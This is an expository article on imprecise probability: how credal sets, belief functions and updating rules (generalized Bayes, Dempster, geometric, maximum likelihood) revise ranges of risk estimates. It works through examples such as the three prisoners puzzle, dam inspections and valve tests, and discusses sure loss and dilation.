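# Updating ranges of risk estimates under imprecise probability

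## Risk as a range of probabilities

Imprecise probability theory represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers use it when the evidence about an event is too thin or contradictory to support a single figure. A risk estimate is then a range. For example, an engineer might report that the probability of a dangerous crack in a dam is between 1% and 20%. Such a range is harder to revise than to state, because there are several rules for updating it and they can give quite different answers from the same evidence. Under some rules, an inspection can widen the engineer's range whatever the inspector finds.

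Suppose that the 1% and the 20% come from two models of how concrete ages, that a third model gives 5%, and that all three fit the records equally well. Their average, 8.7%, hides how much they disagree, since three models that all gave 8.7% would have the same average. The average also depends on equal weights, which nobody chose for a reason. Putting 80% of the weight on the lowest estimate, 15% on the middle one and 5% on the highest gives 2.6%, while reversing the weights gives 16.8%.

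Averaging can also make two events dependent when every model treats them as independent. Suppose the events are cracks in two such dams, far apart. The models then give the event "both dams are cracked" probabilities of 0.01%, 0.25% and 4%, with an average of 1.4%. Squaring the averaged 8.7% gives only 0.75%, so under the averaged distribution a crack in one dam makes a crack in the other more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes the same point with two distributions that give a pair of independent events probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. A defender of averaging can reply that if one of the models is right and nobody knows which, a crack in one dam is a reason to suspect the 20% model, and so to think a crack in the other dam more likely. That is correct, but how much more likely again depends on the weights.

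Real disagreements can be much larger than this one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of concerned forecasters put it at 0.25. The average, about 0.13, doesn't represent either group's view.

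### The credal set and its two bounds

The alternative is to keep all the distributions that the evidence leaves open. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a family a *credal set*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests picturing it as a committee, with each distribution as the opinion of one member. The *lower probability* of an event A is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest:

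$$\underline{P}(A)=\inf_{P\in\Pi}P(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A)=\sup_{P\in\Pi}P(A),$$

where Π is the credal set. (The infimum and supremum are the minimum and maximum, with allowance for infinite families that approach a bound without reaching it.) For the cracked dam the two numbers are 1% and 20%. The 5% model leaves no trace in them. Levi also wanted every weighted average of two members to count as a member, on the ground that each is a possible resolution of the conflict between them. This fills in the values between 1% and 20% and leaves the ends where they were, though it also lets back in the averages that tie the two dams together, and the Encyclopedia counts that as a puzzle for his view.

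The two bounds carry the same information once one looks at the opposite event as well. The three models give "no crack" probabilities of 99%, 95% and 80%. The smallest of these, 80%, comes from the very model that made a crack most likely, and in general

$$\overline{P}(A)=1-\underline{P}(\text{not }A).$$

Mathematicians call this relation *conjugacy*. It also gives a way to measure how much the evidence leaves undecided. Under a single distribution, the probabilities of "crack" and "no crack" always add up to 100%. Here the lower probabilities are 1% and 80%, which add up to 81%, and the 19-point shortfall equals the width of the range.

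The widest possible range, from 0 to 1, excludes nothing and is called *vacuous*. The usual example is a coin of unknown bias. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses has good reason to give heads a probability of 0.5. Someone who has never seen the coin tossed, and has no idea how it was made, can reach 0.5 only by noting that nothing favours either side. In standard probability theory, both people have the same probability. With credal sets, the first has the single value 0.5 and the second has the whole interval from 0 to 1. Defenders of a single number reply that the difference shows up after the next toss, when the first person's probability will barely shift and the second's will shift a lot. This is true, but it does not explain why it might be sensible to prefer a bet on the familiar coin now.

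### Prices for a bet, or doubt about a model

The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* is the main treatise on the subject, interpreted the lower and upper probabilities as prices. Suppose a contract pays 100 euros if the dam turns out to be cracked. Someone whose range is 1% to 20% will buy the contract for anything below 1 euro and sell it for anything above 20 euros, but will do neither at prices in between. Per euro of payout, the lower probability is her highest buying price and the upper probability is her lowest selling price. Someone with a single probability has no such gap, because at any price either buying or selling has an expected value of at least zero.

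Conjugacy follows from the prices. If she sells the contract for 20 euros, she gains 20 if the dam is sound and loses 80 if it is cracked. If she pays 80 euros for the opposite contract, which pays 100 if the dam is sound, her gain and loss are the same. So her lowest selling price for one contract must be 100 euros minus her highest buying price for the other.

The prices must also be consistent with one another. In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda describes a contestant who draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. If he is sure that there are no black balls and knows nothing else about the mix, he should pay up to 5,000 for the draw, and he should sell the unseen prize only for more than 10,000. Suppose the host then offers a further prize on the same draw that pays 9,000 for black, 5,000 for red and nothing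 for green. A contestant who pays 5,000 for the original prize and 5,500 for this one has spent 10,500 to win at most 10,000. Walley's requirement of *coherence* forbids such combinations. It also forbids a buying price lower than the one to which a person's other prices already commit them. Walley (1999) explains in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* that prices are coherent exactly when they are the smallest expected values over some set of probability distributions, so a coherent bettor behaves as if she had a credal set.

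Many people who report ranges think that one distribution is correct but that they do not know which. They use the range as a sensitivity analysis, to show how far the answer moves as they try the candidates. The statistician I. J. Good took a similar view when he described belief as a black box containing a precise probability function that a person can only partly see. Levi disagreed, because he thought a person could refuse to name a number after clearly judging that the evidence did not warrant one.

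The two readings differ on an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, so the probability of red is 1/3 and that of blue is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution, even a hidden one, fits both. A credal set combined with some caution about wide ranges does. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that people do not always have a precise probability in mind. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, attribute the choices to a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has rigged it.

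The mathematics is the same on either reading.

### Weights placed on sets of outcomes

Even without rival models, a range can come from a single source of evidence that is too coarse. Lohn uses the example of a six-sided die. An observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. One sixth of the weight belongs to "star" and two sixths to "no star". The remaining three sixths, for the unseen faces, belong to the pair {star, no star} as a whole, because the evidence gives no basis for dividing them.

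The *belief* in an event is the total weight on sets that lie entirely inside it. For a star this is 1/6. The *plausibility* of an event is the total weight on sets that overlap it, here 1/6 + 3/6 = 4/6, or equivalently one minus the belief in its opposite, 1 − 2/6. A credal set gives the same numbers, because the die has one, two, three or four starred faces and the probability of a star is therefore between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn also considers a more familiar answer, 1/3, the share of stars among the faces seen so far, which assumes that the hidden half of the die resembles the visible half.

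Measurements often produce such weights. The lecture slides *Imprecise probability foundations* (Quaeghebeur, 2026) describe a cheap blood test that cannot tell group A from group B. Of eight samples, five come back as "A or B", one as AB and two as O. The set {A, B} therefore gets a weight of 5/8, and the share of group A in the sample can be anything from 0 to 5/8. A better test on the same samples finds three of group A, a share of 3/8.

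Functions built from weights in this way are called belief functions, and every one of them gives the lower probabilities of some credal set. But some credal sets have lower probabilities that are not belief functions. In an example from Walley, a coin is tossed twice. Each toss has probability exactly 1/2 of heads, but the tosses may be connected in any way; someone might lay the coin down the second time to match the first result, or to oppose it. "Both heads" then has a range from 0 to 1/2, and "at least one head" has a range from 1/2 to 1. In a belief function, the belief in "A or B" plus the belief in "A and B" can never be smaller than the belief in A plus the belief in B. If A is heads on the first toss and B is heads on the second, the lower probabilities give 1/2 + 0 for the first sum and 1/2 + 1/2 for the second, so no set of weights can produce them. Lohn warns that once an analyst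 merges conflicting sources, belief and plausibility may no longer bound the probability in any simple way.

### Where the two traditions came from

Belief functions and betting prices have separate histories, and each tradition has its own method of learning from evidence. In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967), Arthur Dempster derived upper and lower probabilities by starting with an ordinary probability distribution on one space and linking each of its points to a set of points in another. He also gave a rule for conditioning these probabilities and combining sources. Glenn Shafer's *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) treated the lower probabilities as degrees of support rather than bounds, and made Dempster's rule of combination the foundation of the theory. The betting tradition goes back to Bruno de Finetti, who defined probability through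 a single fair price for each bet. Levi argued for sets of distributions from 1974 onwards, Peter Williams worked out lower and upper prices in 1975, and Walley's 1991 book developed this work into a full theory of statistics.

### Bayes' rule, and where it stops

For a single distribution there is no dispute about how to learn. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of A after evidence B:

$$P(A\mid B)=\frac{P(A)\,P(B\mid A)}{P(B)}.$$

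Under the 5% model, 50 of 1,000 dams have cracks. An inspection with a *detection rate* of 80% (the probability of an alarm when there is a crack) sets off an alarm for 40 of them. If its *false-alarm rate* (the probability of an alarm when there is no crack) is 10%, it also sets off an alarm for 95 of the 950 sound dams. The probability of a crack is therefore 40/135, or about 30%, after an alarm and 10/865, or about 1.2%, after a clean inspection. Because an alarm raises the probability of a crack, a clean inspection has to lower it. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) points out that, with a precise distribution, an event can count in favour of a hypothesis only if its absence counts against it.

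After an alarm, the same calculation on the other two models raises the probability from 1% to 7.5% in one and from 20% to 67% in the other. Updating a range requires the distributions themselves, because the old range does not determine the new one. Walley shows this with a football match that the home team may win, draw or lose. He describes two credal sets with identical ranges for all three results: 1/3 to 1/2 for a win, 1/4 to 1/2 for a draw, and 0 to 1/3 for a loss. The smaller set contains only distributions in which a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw at least as probable as a loss. Once it is known that the team did not lose, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution gives a lower probability of a win of 1/2 in the smaller set and 2/5 in the larger one.

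Even when the full family of distributions is considered, Bayes' rule does not settle whether a distribution that predicted the evidence poorly should stay in the family. Before the inspection, the 1% model gave an alarm a probability of 10.7%, the 5% model 13.5% and the 20% model 24%. The 20% model therefore predicted the alarm more than twice as well as the 1% model. If a statistician had started with equal weights on the three models, Bayes' rule would shift those weights to about 22%, 28% and 50% after an alarm. A credal set has no such weights, so Bayes' rule only updates each distribution separately.

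One analyst may keep all three models, since the alarm has refuted none of them, and report a range from 7.5% to 67%. Another may keep only the model that best predicted the alarm and report a single figure of 67%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly to every model they kept. Gong and Meng attribute the disagreement to the gap between the lower and upper probability of the evidence. When these differ, "supported by the evidence" and "not contradicted by the evidence" become different conditions, and an analyst has to choose one. The sensitivity reading gives the stricter analyst some support, because if one model is correct and the others are mistaken, a bad prediction is some evidence that a model is one of the mistaken ones. On Levi's view that evidence is much weaker, since the set of models never represented a search for a single true one.

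## Three prisoners: one piece of evidence, three rules

Three men, A, B and C, are on death row. The authorities have chosen one of them at random for parole but have not yet announced his name. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. A argues that at least one of them must die, so a name will reveal nothing about his own chances. The guard, who knows the result and never lies, answers that B will die. What is the probability that A lives?

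This puzzle is a good test of updating rules because it leaves only one probability unspecified. The guard has to name B if C has the parole, and C if B has it. If A has it, the guard can name either man, and the puzzle doesn't specify how he chooses. Let δ be the probability that he names B when A has the parole. Each value of δ from 0 to 1 gives one member of the credal set.

Over 300 such nights, each prisoner gets the parole on about 100. The guard names B on all of C's nights, on none of B's and on 100δ of A's. So he names B on 100 + 100δ nights, and A lives on 100δ of them:

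$$P(A\text{ lives}\mid\text{guard names }B)=\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

If the guard tosses a coin whenever he is free to choose, δ is 1/2 and A lives on 50 nights out of 150, so A's chance is still 1/3, as he predicted. If the guard names B whenever he can, A's chance is 1/2, and if he names B only when he must, it is 0. Gong and Meng point out that many people assume the coin toss, although nothing in the story supports it. Statisticians make the same kind of assumption when they treat gaps in their data as unrelated to the missing values.

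### Three formulas

Write H for the event of interest and E for the evidence. The *generalized Bayes rule* conditions every member of the credal set and reports the extremes:

$$\underline{P}_{\mathrm{Bayes}}(H\mid E)=\inf_{P\in\Pi}\frac{P(H\cap E)}{P(E)},\qquad \overline{P}_{\mathrm{Bayes}}(H\mid E)=\sup_{P\in\Pi}\frac{P(H\cap E)}{P(E)}.$$

For the prisoners, this means letting δ run from 0 to 1. A's chance was exactly 1/3 before the evidence. Afterwards it is δ/(1 + δ), which rises steadily from 0 to 1/2 as δ increases. C's chance is 1/(1 + δ), which ranges from 1/2 to 1.

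*Dempster's rule of conditioning* takes the largest value of the numerator and the largest value of the denominator separately, and gets the lower probability by conjugacy:

$$\overline{P}_{\mathrm{Dempster}}(H\mid E)=\frac{\overline{P}(H\cap E)}{\overline{P}(E)},\qquad \underline{P}_{\mathrm{Dempster}}(H\mid E)=1-\overline{P}_{\mathrm{Dempster}}(\text{not }H\mid E).$$

The upper probability of "A lives and the guard names B" is 1/3, and the upper probability of "the guard names B" is 2/3. Dividing the first by the second gives 1/2 as the updated upper probability that A lives. For the lower probability, "A dies and the guard names B" can happen only when C has the parole, so its probability is 1/3 under every δ. Dividing this by 2/3 and subtracting the result from one also gives 1/2, so A's updated chance of living is exactly 1/2.

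Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the *geometric rule* in 1977 as an alternative to Dempster's. It uses the smallest values instead:

$$\underline{P}_{\mathrm{geo}}(H\mid E)=\frac{\underline{P}(H\cap E)}{\underline{P}(E)},\qquad \overline{P}_{\mathrm{geo}}(H\mid E)=1-\underline{P}_{\mathrm{geo}}(\text{not }H\mid E).$$

The lower probability of "A lives and the guard names B" is 0, so the new lower probability that A lives is 0. The lower probabilities of "A dies and the guard names B" and "the guard names B" are both 1/3. Their ratio is 1, so the new upper probability that A lives is 1 − 1 = 0, and A's chance of living is exactly 0.

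The last two calculations are easier to follow with weights on sets of outcomes. Three sets each get one third of the weight: "A lives, and the guard names B or C", "B lives, and the guard names C", and "C lives, and the guard names B". Dempster's rule trims each set to the part that fits the evidence, drops any set with nothing left, and rescales the weights, so A's and C's sets remain with equal weight. The geometric rule keeps only the sets that lie wholly inside the evidence, which here leaves only C's, so it is undefined whenever the evidence has a lower probability of zero.

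All three formulas agree when every member of the credal set gives the evidence the same probability, because then the denominator is a constant. Here it runs from 1/3 to 2/3. By symmetry, each rule also gives A the same result if the guard names C:

| Rule | A's chance after "B" | A's chance after "C" | Guard for whom the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | any guard |
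| Dempster | 1/2 | 1/2 | one who always names B when free, and also always names C |
| Geometric | 0 | 0 | one who never names B when free, and also never names C |

The guards in the last two rows cannot exist. When A has the parole, the guard's probabilities of naming B and of naming C must add up to 1, so they cannot both be 1 or both be 0.

The generalized Bayes rule looks like the hardest of the three to compute, since it calls for a search through the whole credal set. For belief functions, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proved that four numbers are enough:

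$$\underline{P}_{\mathrm{Bayes}}(H\mid E)=\frac{\underline{P}(H\cap E)}{\underline{P}(H\cap E)+\overline{P}(\text{not }H\cap E)},\qquad \overline{P}_{\mathrm{Bayes}}(H\mid E)=\frac{\overline{P}(H\cap E)}{\overline{P}(H\cap E)+\underline{P}(\text{not }H\cap E)}.$$

The probability of H given E is x/(x + y), where x is the probability of "H and E" and y is that of "not H and E". It is smallest when x is as small as possible and y is as large as possible, and a single member of a belief function's credal set achieves both. For the prisoners, x ranges from 0 to 1/3 and y is always 1/3, so the bounds are 0 and (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2.

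The shortcut requires a credal set that contains every distribution the bounds allow. Walley's two football sets have the same bounds, so the shortcut gives both the same lower probability of a win once a loss is ruled out, (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5. This value is too low for the smaller set.

### Bets that must lose

Suppose a bettor sets her prices by Dempster's rule. In the evening her probability that A dies is 2/3, so she will pay 60 euros for a contract that pays 100 if he dies. After the guard's answer her probability that A lives is 1/2, so she will pay 45 euros for a contract that pays 100 if he lives. Exactly one contract will pay, so she has spent 105 euros to receive 100. The seller did not need to know anything about the guard, because the bettor would have paid the same if the guard had named C.

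She loses more under the geometric rule. In the evening she pays 30 euros for the contract on A's survival. After the answer, she is certain that he will die and pays 95 euros for the opposite contract. She has then paid 125 euros in all for a return of 100.

Statisticians call this *sure loss*. It occurs when the whole range for an event moves above the old range, or below it, whatever the evidence turns out to be. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the possible answers, the upward form is

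$$\min_i\ \underline{P}(H\mid E_i)>\overline{P}(H).$$

A related fault, *contraction*, occurs when the range narrows whatever the evidence turns out to be. If every possible answer would exclude the same part of the range, the analyst could have excluded that part without asking the question, so the narrowing does not come from the answer, although it looks like fast learning.

Gong and Meng construct an opinion poll in which this happens. The poll asks voters whether they support Clinton or Trump, and whether they are Democrats or Republicans. Each of the four complete pairs of answers comes from 10% of respondents. Another 10% name only Clinton, 10% only Trump, 10% only the Democrats and 10% only the Republicans, while 20% answer neither question. Clinton's support is therefore between 30% and 70%. The geometric rule narrows this range to between 10/30 and 20/30, or 33% to 67%, among Democrats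 and Republicans alike. For both parties, Dempster's rule widens it to 29% to 71%, and the generalized Bayes rule widens it to 17% to 83%. When a range widens whatever the evidence, as it does under these two rules, this is called *dilation*. Gong and Meng prove that when a question has two possible answers, if either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule widens a range after both answers, the other narrows it.

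### Why keeping every distribution avoids both faults

The generalized Bayes rule can produce neither sure loss nor contraction. To see why, take the member P* of the credal set that gives H its lowest probability. By the law of total probability,

$$\underline{P}(H)=P^*(H)=\sum_i P^*(E_i)\,P^*(H\mid E_i).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the updated probabilities, and an average cannot be smaller than every number in it. So for at least one answer, P*(H | Eᵢ) is no higher than the old lower probability. The new lower probability after that answer is the smallest value over all members, including P*, so it is no higher than the old one either. The same argument, applied to the member that gives H its highest probability, shows that after at least one answer the upper probability is no lower than before. This rules out contraction, which requires a bound to move inwards after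 every answer. It also rules out upward sure loss, which requires the lower bound to rise above the old upper bound after every answer, and downward sure loss, which requires the upper bound to fall below the old lower bound after every answer.

The proof uses the same distribution for every possible answer. Dempster's rule in effect uses δ = 1 after "B" and δ = 0 after "C". Because these are different distributions, the law of total probability does not apply when their results are combined.

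The generalized Bayes rule also takes its extremes from different distributions, and this limits how one may read its results. Let x be A's chance after "B" and y his chance after "C". Under a guard with habit δ they are δ/(1 + δ) and (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). Eliminating δ gives

$$y=\frac{1-2x}{2-3x}.$$

x and y can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2, but they cannot both be high or both be low. If x is 1/2, y is 0, and if x is 0.4, y is 0.25. Someone who plans for both answers together and assumes the worst for each is therefore planning for a guard who cannot exist. Gong and Meng call this a form of overfitting. The criticism is fair for plans made in advance, but it does not apply to the result for a single answer, because once the guard has named B, every value from 0 to 1/2 is possible.

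Such a wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If the guard offers to let A trade fates with C, A should accept, because his own chance is at most 1/2 and C's is at least 1/2. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant who has seen a goat behind one door may switch to the other closed door. Switching never reduces the contestant's chance of winning, whatever the host's habit.

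### Maximum-likelihood updating

An analyst who finds the range of 0 to 1/2 too wide might keep only the guards who made the answer most likely, as the stricter analyst of the dam kept only the 20% model. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied this rule, *maximum-likelihood updating*, in 1993. The guard names B with probability (1 + δ)/3, which is highest at δ = 1. Keeping only that value makes A's chance 1/2, the same as under Dempster's rule.

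Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that the two rules always agree under certain conditions, which Grove and Halpern (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, summarise:

- Every weighted average of two members of the credal set is also a member.
- The set contains every distribution that satisfies its lower probabilities.
- For any two events F and G, the lower probabilities of "F or G" and "F and G" add up to at least as much as those of F and G.

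The credal set of a belief function meets all of these conditions. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *Comment*, explain why they matter. Dempster's formula divides the largest probability of "H and E" by the largest probability of E, and those two maxima could come from different members of the set. When the conditions hold, one member attains both, so the ratio is an ordinary conditional probability under a distribution that gives E its highest probability. The geometric rule likewise conditions the members that give E its lowest probability.

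The three dam models do not meet the conditions, because they all fix the inspection's detection rate at exactly 80%, while other distributions with different detection rates satisfy the same bounds. After an alarm, maximum-likelihood updating keeps the 20% model and gives 67%. Dempster's formula gives the same upper probability, 16% divided by 24%. To get the lower probability, it divides the largest probability of a false alarm, 9.9% in the 1% model, by the 24% from the 20% model, then subtracts the resulting 41% from 100%. The lower end of the range is therefore 59%, a figure that combines numbers from two incompatible models.

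With maximum-likelihood updating, the order of the evidence can also matter. Suppose a second inspection of the dam has the same error rates as the first, their errors are independent, and only one of the two raises an alarm. If the alarm comes first, the rule keeps only the 20% model, and the final probability of a crack is 31%. If the clean inspection comes first, the rule keeps only the 1% model, and the final probability is 1.8%. The generalized Bayes rule gives a range from 1.8% to 31% in either order.

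Grove and Halpern treat this as a violation of an axiom. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had shown that, for a single distribution, Bayes' rule is the only rule that gives the evidence probability 1 and whose result does not depend on how finely one describes the possibilities. Many rules for credal sets meet both requirements, including maximum-likelihood updating, so Grove and Halpern add others. Updating on two pieces of evidence in turn must give the same result as updating on both together. Evidence that was already certain must change nothing. What happens to one distribution must not depend on which others are in the set, a condition that maximum-likelihood updating also breaks. Another axiom requires either that a single distribution turn into at most one distribution or that there be a cap on how far a small probability can grow.

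Even these axioms allow two rules. One conditions every distribution in the set on the evidence. The other, called constraining, discards every distribution that gave the evidence a probability below one, so in the prisoners' case it would leave none. A final axiom eliminates constraining. It requires only that a rule sometimes keep at least one distribution after uncertain evidence.

This is weaker support for the generalized Bayes rule than van Fraassen's result is for Bayes' rule. Grove and Halpern say that the axiom about single distributions is strong and less compelling than the original two, and they expect maximum-likelihood updating to suit some problems. Independence from order also holds only if the analyst keeps the distributions. If the analyst instead stores the bounds of a belief function and rebuilds a credal set from them at each step, the order of the evidence can affect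 the result under the generalized Bayes rule, but not under Dempster's rule.

### Can one rule be best in general?

Gong and Meng conclude that no rule is right for every problem. None of the three meets even two modest requirements, avoiding sure loss and being able to learn from a vacuous range. Dempster's rule can lead to sure loss, and the generalized Bayes and geometric rules leave a range of 0 to 1 unchanged. Gong and Meng also think that how serious a fault is depends on what the range means. If the bounds are betting prices, sure loss is unacceptable, while a wider range only means fewer bets. If the range is meant to approximate a true value, an update that is certain to widen it defeats that purpose, but a jump to a new range may be harmless, because statisticians can often derive several valid, non-overlapping intervals from the same data. That does not justify Dempster's rule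 in the prisoner problem, though, because 1/2 cannot be correct after both of the guard's possible answers, however the guard chooses between them.

*Statistical Science* published their article in 2021 with four comments. Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, objects that they make the theory look shakier than it is. He argues that taking avoidance of sure loss as a basic principle rules out Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, except in special cases where they are guaranteed to be safe. He would always use the generalized Bayes rule and deal with wide ranges when choosing a decision rule. He concedes that this partly moves the problem, because no decision rule is clearly best either. Still, the decision rule seems the better place to handle it, because a cautious decision rule can be changed later, whereas a distribution that an updating rule has discarded is gone from all later calculations.

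Augustin and Schollmeyer prefer a compromise, a "soft" rule that Marco Cattaneo had introduced earlier. It keeps every distribution that gave the evidence at least a fraction α of the highest probability any member gave it. Setting α to 0 gives the generalized Bayes rule, and setting it to 1 gives maximum-likelihood updating. For the dam, α = 1/2 means that a model must have given the alarm a probability of at least 12%. The 1% model gave it 10.7%, so it is excluded, and the range becomes 30% to 67%. This seems a sensible way to treat a model that has predicted badly, but the rule can still lead to sure loss. In the prisoners' case, with α = 0.9, A's chance is between 4/9 and 1/2 whichever man the guard names, so the whole range is above his original 1/3. The same happens for any α above 3/4. Augustin and Schollmeyer accept that soft rules are not coherent in Walley's sense.

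Liu and Martin (2021), in *Comment*, instead judge a rule by how often it misleads. They require that, for any threshold, the probability that a statement is true but receives an upper probability at or below the threshold must not exceed the threshold. Dempster's rule fails because it gives "A dies" an upper probability of 1/2 every night, although A dies on two nights in three. The geometric rule fails because it gives "A lives" an upper probability of 0, although A lives on one night in three. The generalized Bayes rule passes here, as it does whenever the credal set contains the true distribution.

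Liu and Martin then give "A lives" a range from 0 to 1/3 whatever the guard answers. This range is better by their own standard because it also passes the test and is narrower. But the test counts errors over all nights, including those when the guard names C. If the guard names B whenever he can, A lives on half of the nights when the guard names B, which is above the range's maximum of 1/3. The right range is still 0 to 1/2 for someone who has heard a particular answer and wants to know what it implies.

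### What could the guard have said?

Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, doubts that updating rules can do as much as the others hope. He argues that conditioning on evidence is legitimate only if there was a *protocol*, an advance specification of what one might learn and when. Three yes-or-no observations made in a fixed order have eight possible sequences and therefore 256 events, but an observer can be in only 15 states of knowledge (1 + 2 + 4 + 8, from the start to the last observation). The betting arguments for conditioning apply only to those 15. Often nobody can write such a protocol, and unforeseen evidence then requires other methods of judgement.

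The three prisoners example shows how much the protocol matters. Suppose A had asked, "Will B die?" The guard would say yes on 200 nights out of 300, and A would live on 100 of those. A's chance of living would be 1/2 after a yes, which is Dempster's answer, and 0 after a no. There is no sure loss, because the guard's other possible answer is "no" instead of another man's name.

In *Updating with belief functions, ordinal conditional functions and possibility measures*, Dubois and Prade (2013) give one of the strongest defences of Dempster's rule. They argue that a belief function need not bound any unknown probability. A belief of 0 can mean only that no evidence supports the event. Dempster's rule of combination then merges independent sources by keeping the possibilities they jointly leave open, and conditioning is the special case in which one source is certain. Shafer takes the same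 view. In a 1990 passage that Augustin and Schollmeyer quote, he warned that people who treat beliefs as bounds on true probabilities and then combine them by Dempster's rule are likely to get "erroneous and misleading results". Objections based on credal sets therefore don't address the rule's intended use.

The prisoners are then a fair example only if the guard is an independent source. He isn't, because A's question prevented him from naming A, and his choice between B and C depends on the draw and on his habit. A clerk who glimpsed one name at random on the list of the two condemned men, and read B's, would fit much better. He would be as likely to read B's name if A had the parole as if C had it, so A's chance would be 1/2.

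Gong and Meng make a similar point with a fight between a boxer and a wrestler, where we know nothing about either fighter. Someone also tosses a fair coin, and a witness reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule then gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2 of winning. There is no basis for this number if the witness just saw both results and noticed that they matched. If he learned that the coin decides the fight, 1/2 is correct, but he has then discovered a fact about how the world works, and the model itself should change.

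Dubois and Prade describe the generalized Bayes rule as closer to forgetting than to learning when it turns a body of evidence into a range from 0 to 1. They also criticize Dempster's rule of combination for treating old and new information alike, although updating normally gives them different roles. The defence of Dempster's rule offers little help when a range comes from rival risk models. The three dam models are competing descriptions of the same concrete, and the probability of an alarm depends on which of them is right. An analyst who wants a narrower range than 7.5% to 67% after the alarm has to give a reason for dropping a model.

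## A test whose link to the hazard is unknown: ranges that widen either way

A manufacturer cuts open a large sample of its valves and finds that exactly 10% have a dangerous flaw. It tests a second large sample with ultrasound, and exactly 90% pass. Nobody has tested a valve and then cut it open, so nobody knows whether the flawed valves are the ones that fail. A new valve passes the test. What is the probability that it is flawed?

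For the dam, the engineers knew the inspection's error rates but had three different starting probabilities. Here the starting probability is exact and the error rates are unknown. Let t be the proportion of all valves that are flawed and still pass. The known totals then determine the other three proportions:

| | Passes | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | t | 0.1 − t | 0.1 |
| Sound | 0.9 − t | t | 0.9 |
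| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

None of these can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.1. The same bounds follow from a general rule that Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, give for any two events A and B:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;P(A)+P(B)-1\bigr)\;\le\;P(A\cap B)\;\le\;\min\bigl(P(A),\,P(B)\bigr).$$

For "flawed and passes", the lower bound is 0.1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0 and the upper bound is 0.1. For "sound and passes", the bounds are 0.8 and 0.9.

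Each value of t gives one member of the credal set, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{t}{0.9},\qquad P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{0.1-t}{0.1}=1-10t.$$

As t goes from 0 to 0.1, the first of these rises from 0 to 1/9 and the second falls from 1 to 0. The manufacturer started with an exact 10%. After a pass it has a range from 0 to 1/9, and after a failure it has a range from 0 to 1. Four of the possible tests show where these numbers come from:

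| t | Kind of test | Flawed, after a pass | Flawed, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | perfect | 0% | 100% |
| 0.02 | good | 2.2% | 80% |
| 0.09 | useless | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | perverse: only sound valves fail | 11.1% | 0% |

A failed test widens the range of risk estimates much more than a pass does. Out of 1,000 valves, 100 are flawed and 100 fail. The valves that fail could all be flawed, or none of them could be, so the proportion of flawed valves among them could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The 900 valves that pass include at most 100 flawed ones, so the proportion among them is at most about 11%.

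A different updating rule would not help. Every member of the credal set assigns a pass a probability of 0.9, so all the rules applied to the prisoners example give the same result here.

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Suppose that exactly one of the results E₁, E₂ and so on will occur, and that each has a positive lower probability. The results *dilate* the event A if, for every i,

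$$\underline{P}(A\mid E_i)<\underline{P}(A)\le\overline{P}(A)<\overline{P}(A\mid E_i).$$

The valve test meets this definition, and so does the guard's answer in the prisoners' puzzle. The starting probability does not have to be exact. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (Stewart and Nielsen, 2022) gives an example in which two distributions put an event's starting probability between 21% and 31%. The range widens to 2.6% to 33% after one result and 2.6% to 48% after the other.

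### Disagreement about the direction of the evidence

The members of the valve set disagree about whether a pass is good news. Below t = 0.09 a pass lowers the probability of a flaw, and above it a pass raises it. Pedersen and Wheeler measure this kind of dependence with the ratio

$$S_P(A,E)=\frac{P(A\cap E)}{P(A)\,P(E)},$$

which is 1 when A and E are independent, above 1 when each makes the other more likely, and below 1 when each makes the other less likely. For a flaw and a pass, it is t/0.09.

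Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that dilation requires at least one member of the credal set with S below 1 and another with S above 1. When a range widens after some result, the member that gives the new lower probability has an updated probability below the old lower bound. Its starting probability was not below that bound, so the result lowered it, and its S is less than 1. In the same way, the result raised the probability of the member that gives the new upper probability, so its S is greater than 1. If the credal set also includes all weighted averages of its members, the event and the result are independent under some member between these two, which in the valve case is the one where the test is useless.

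They also proved that dilation is certain if, for every possible result, some member that started at the bottom of the range falls and some member that started at the top rises. When the starting probability is exact, all members start at the same value, so dilation occurs if and only if, for each result, at least one member falls and at least one rises. This is easy to check with two possible results, because a member that falls after a pass must rise after a failure.

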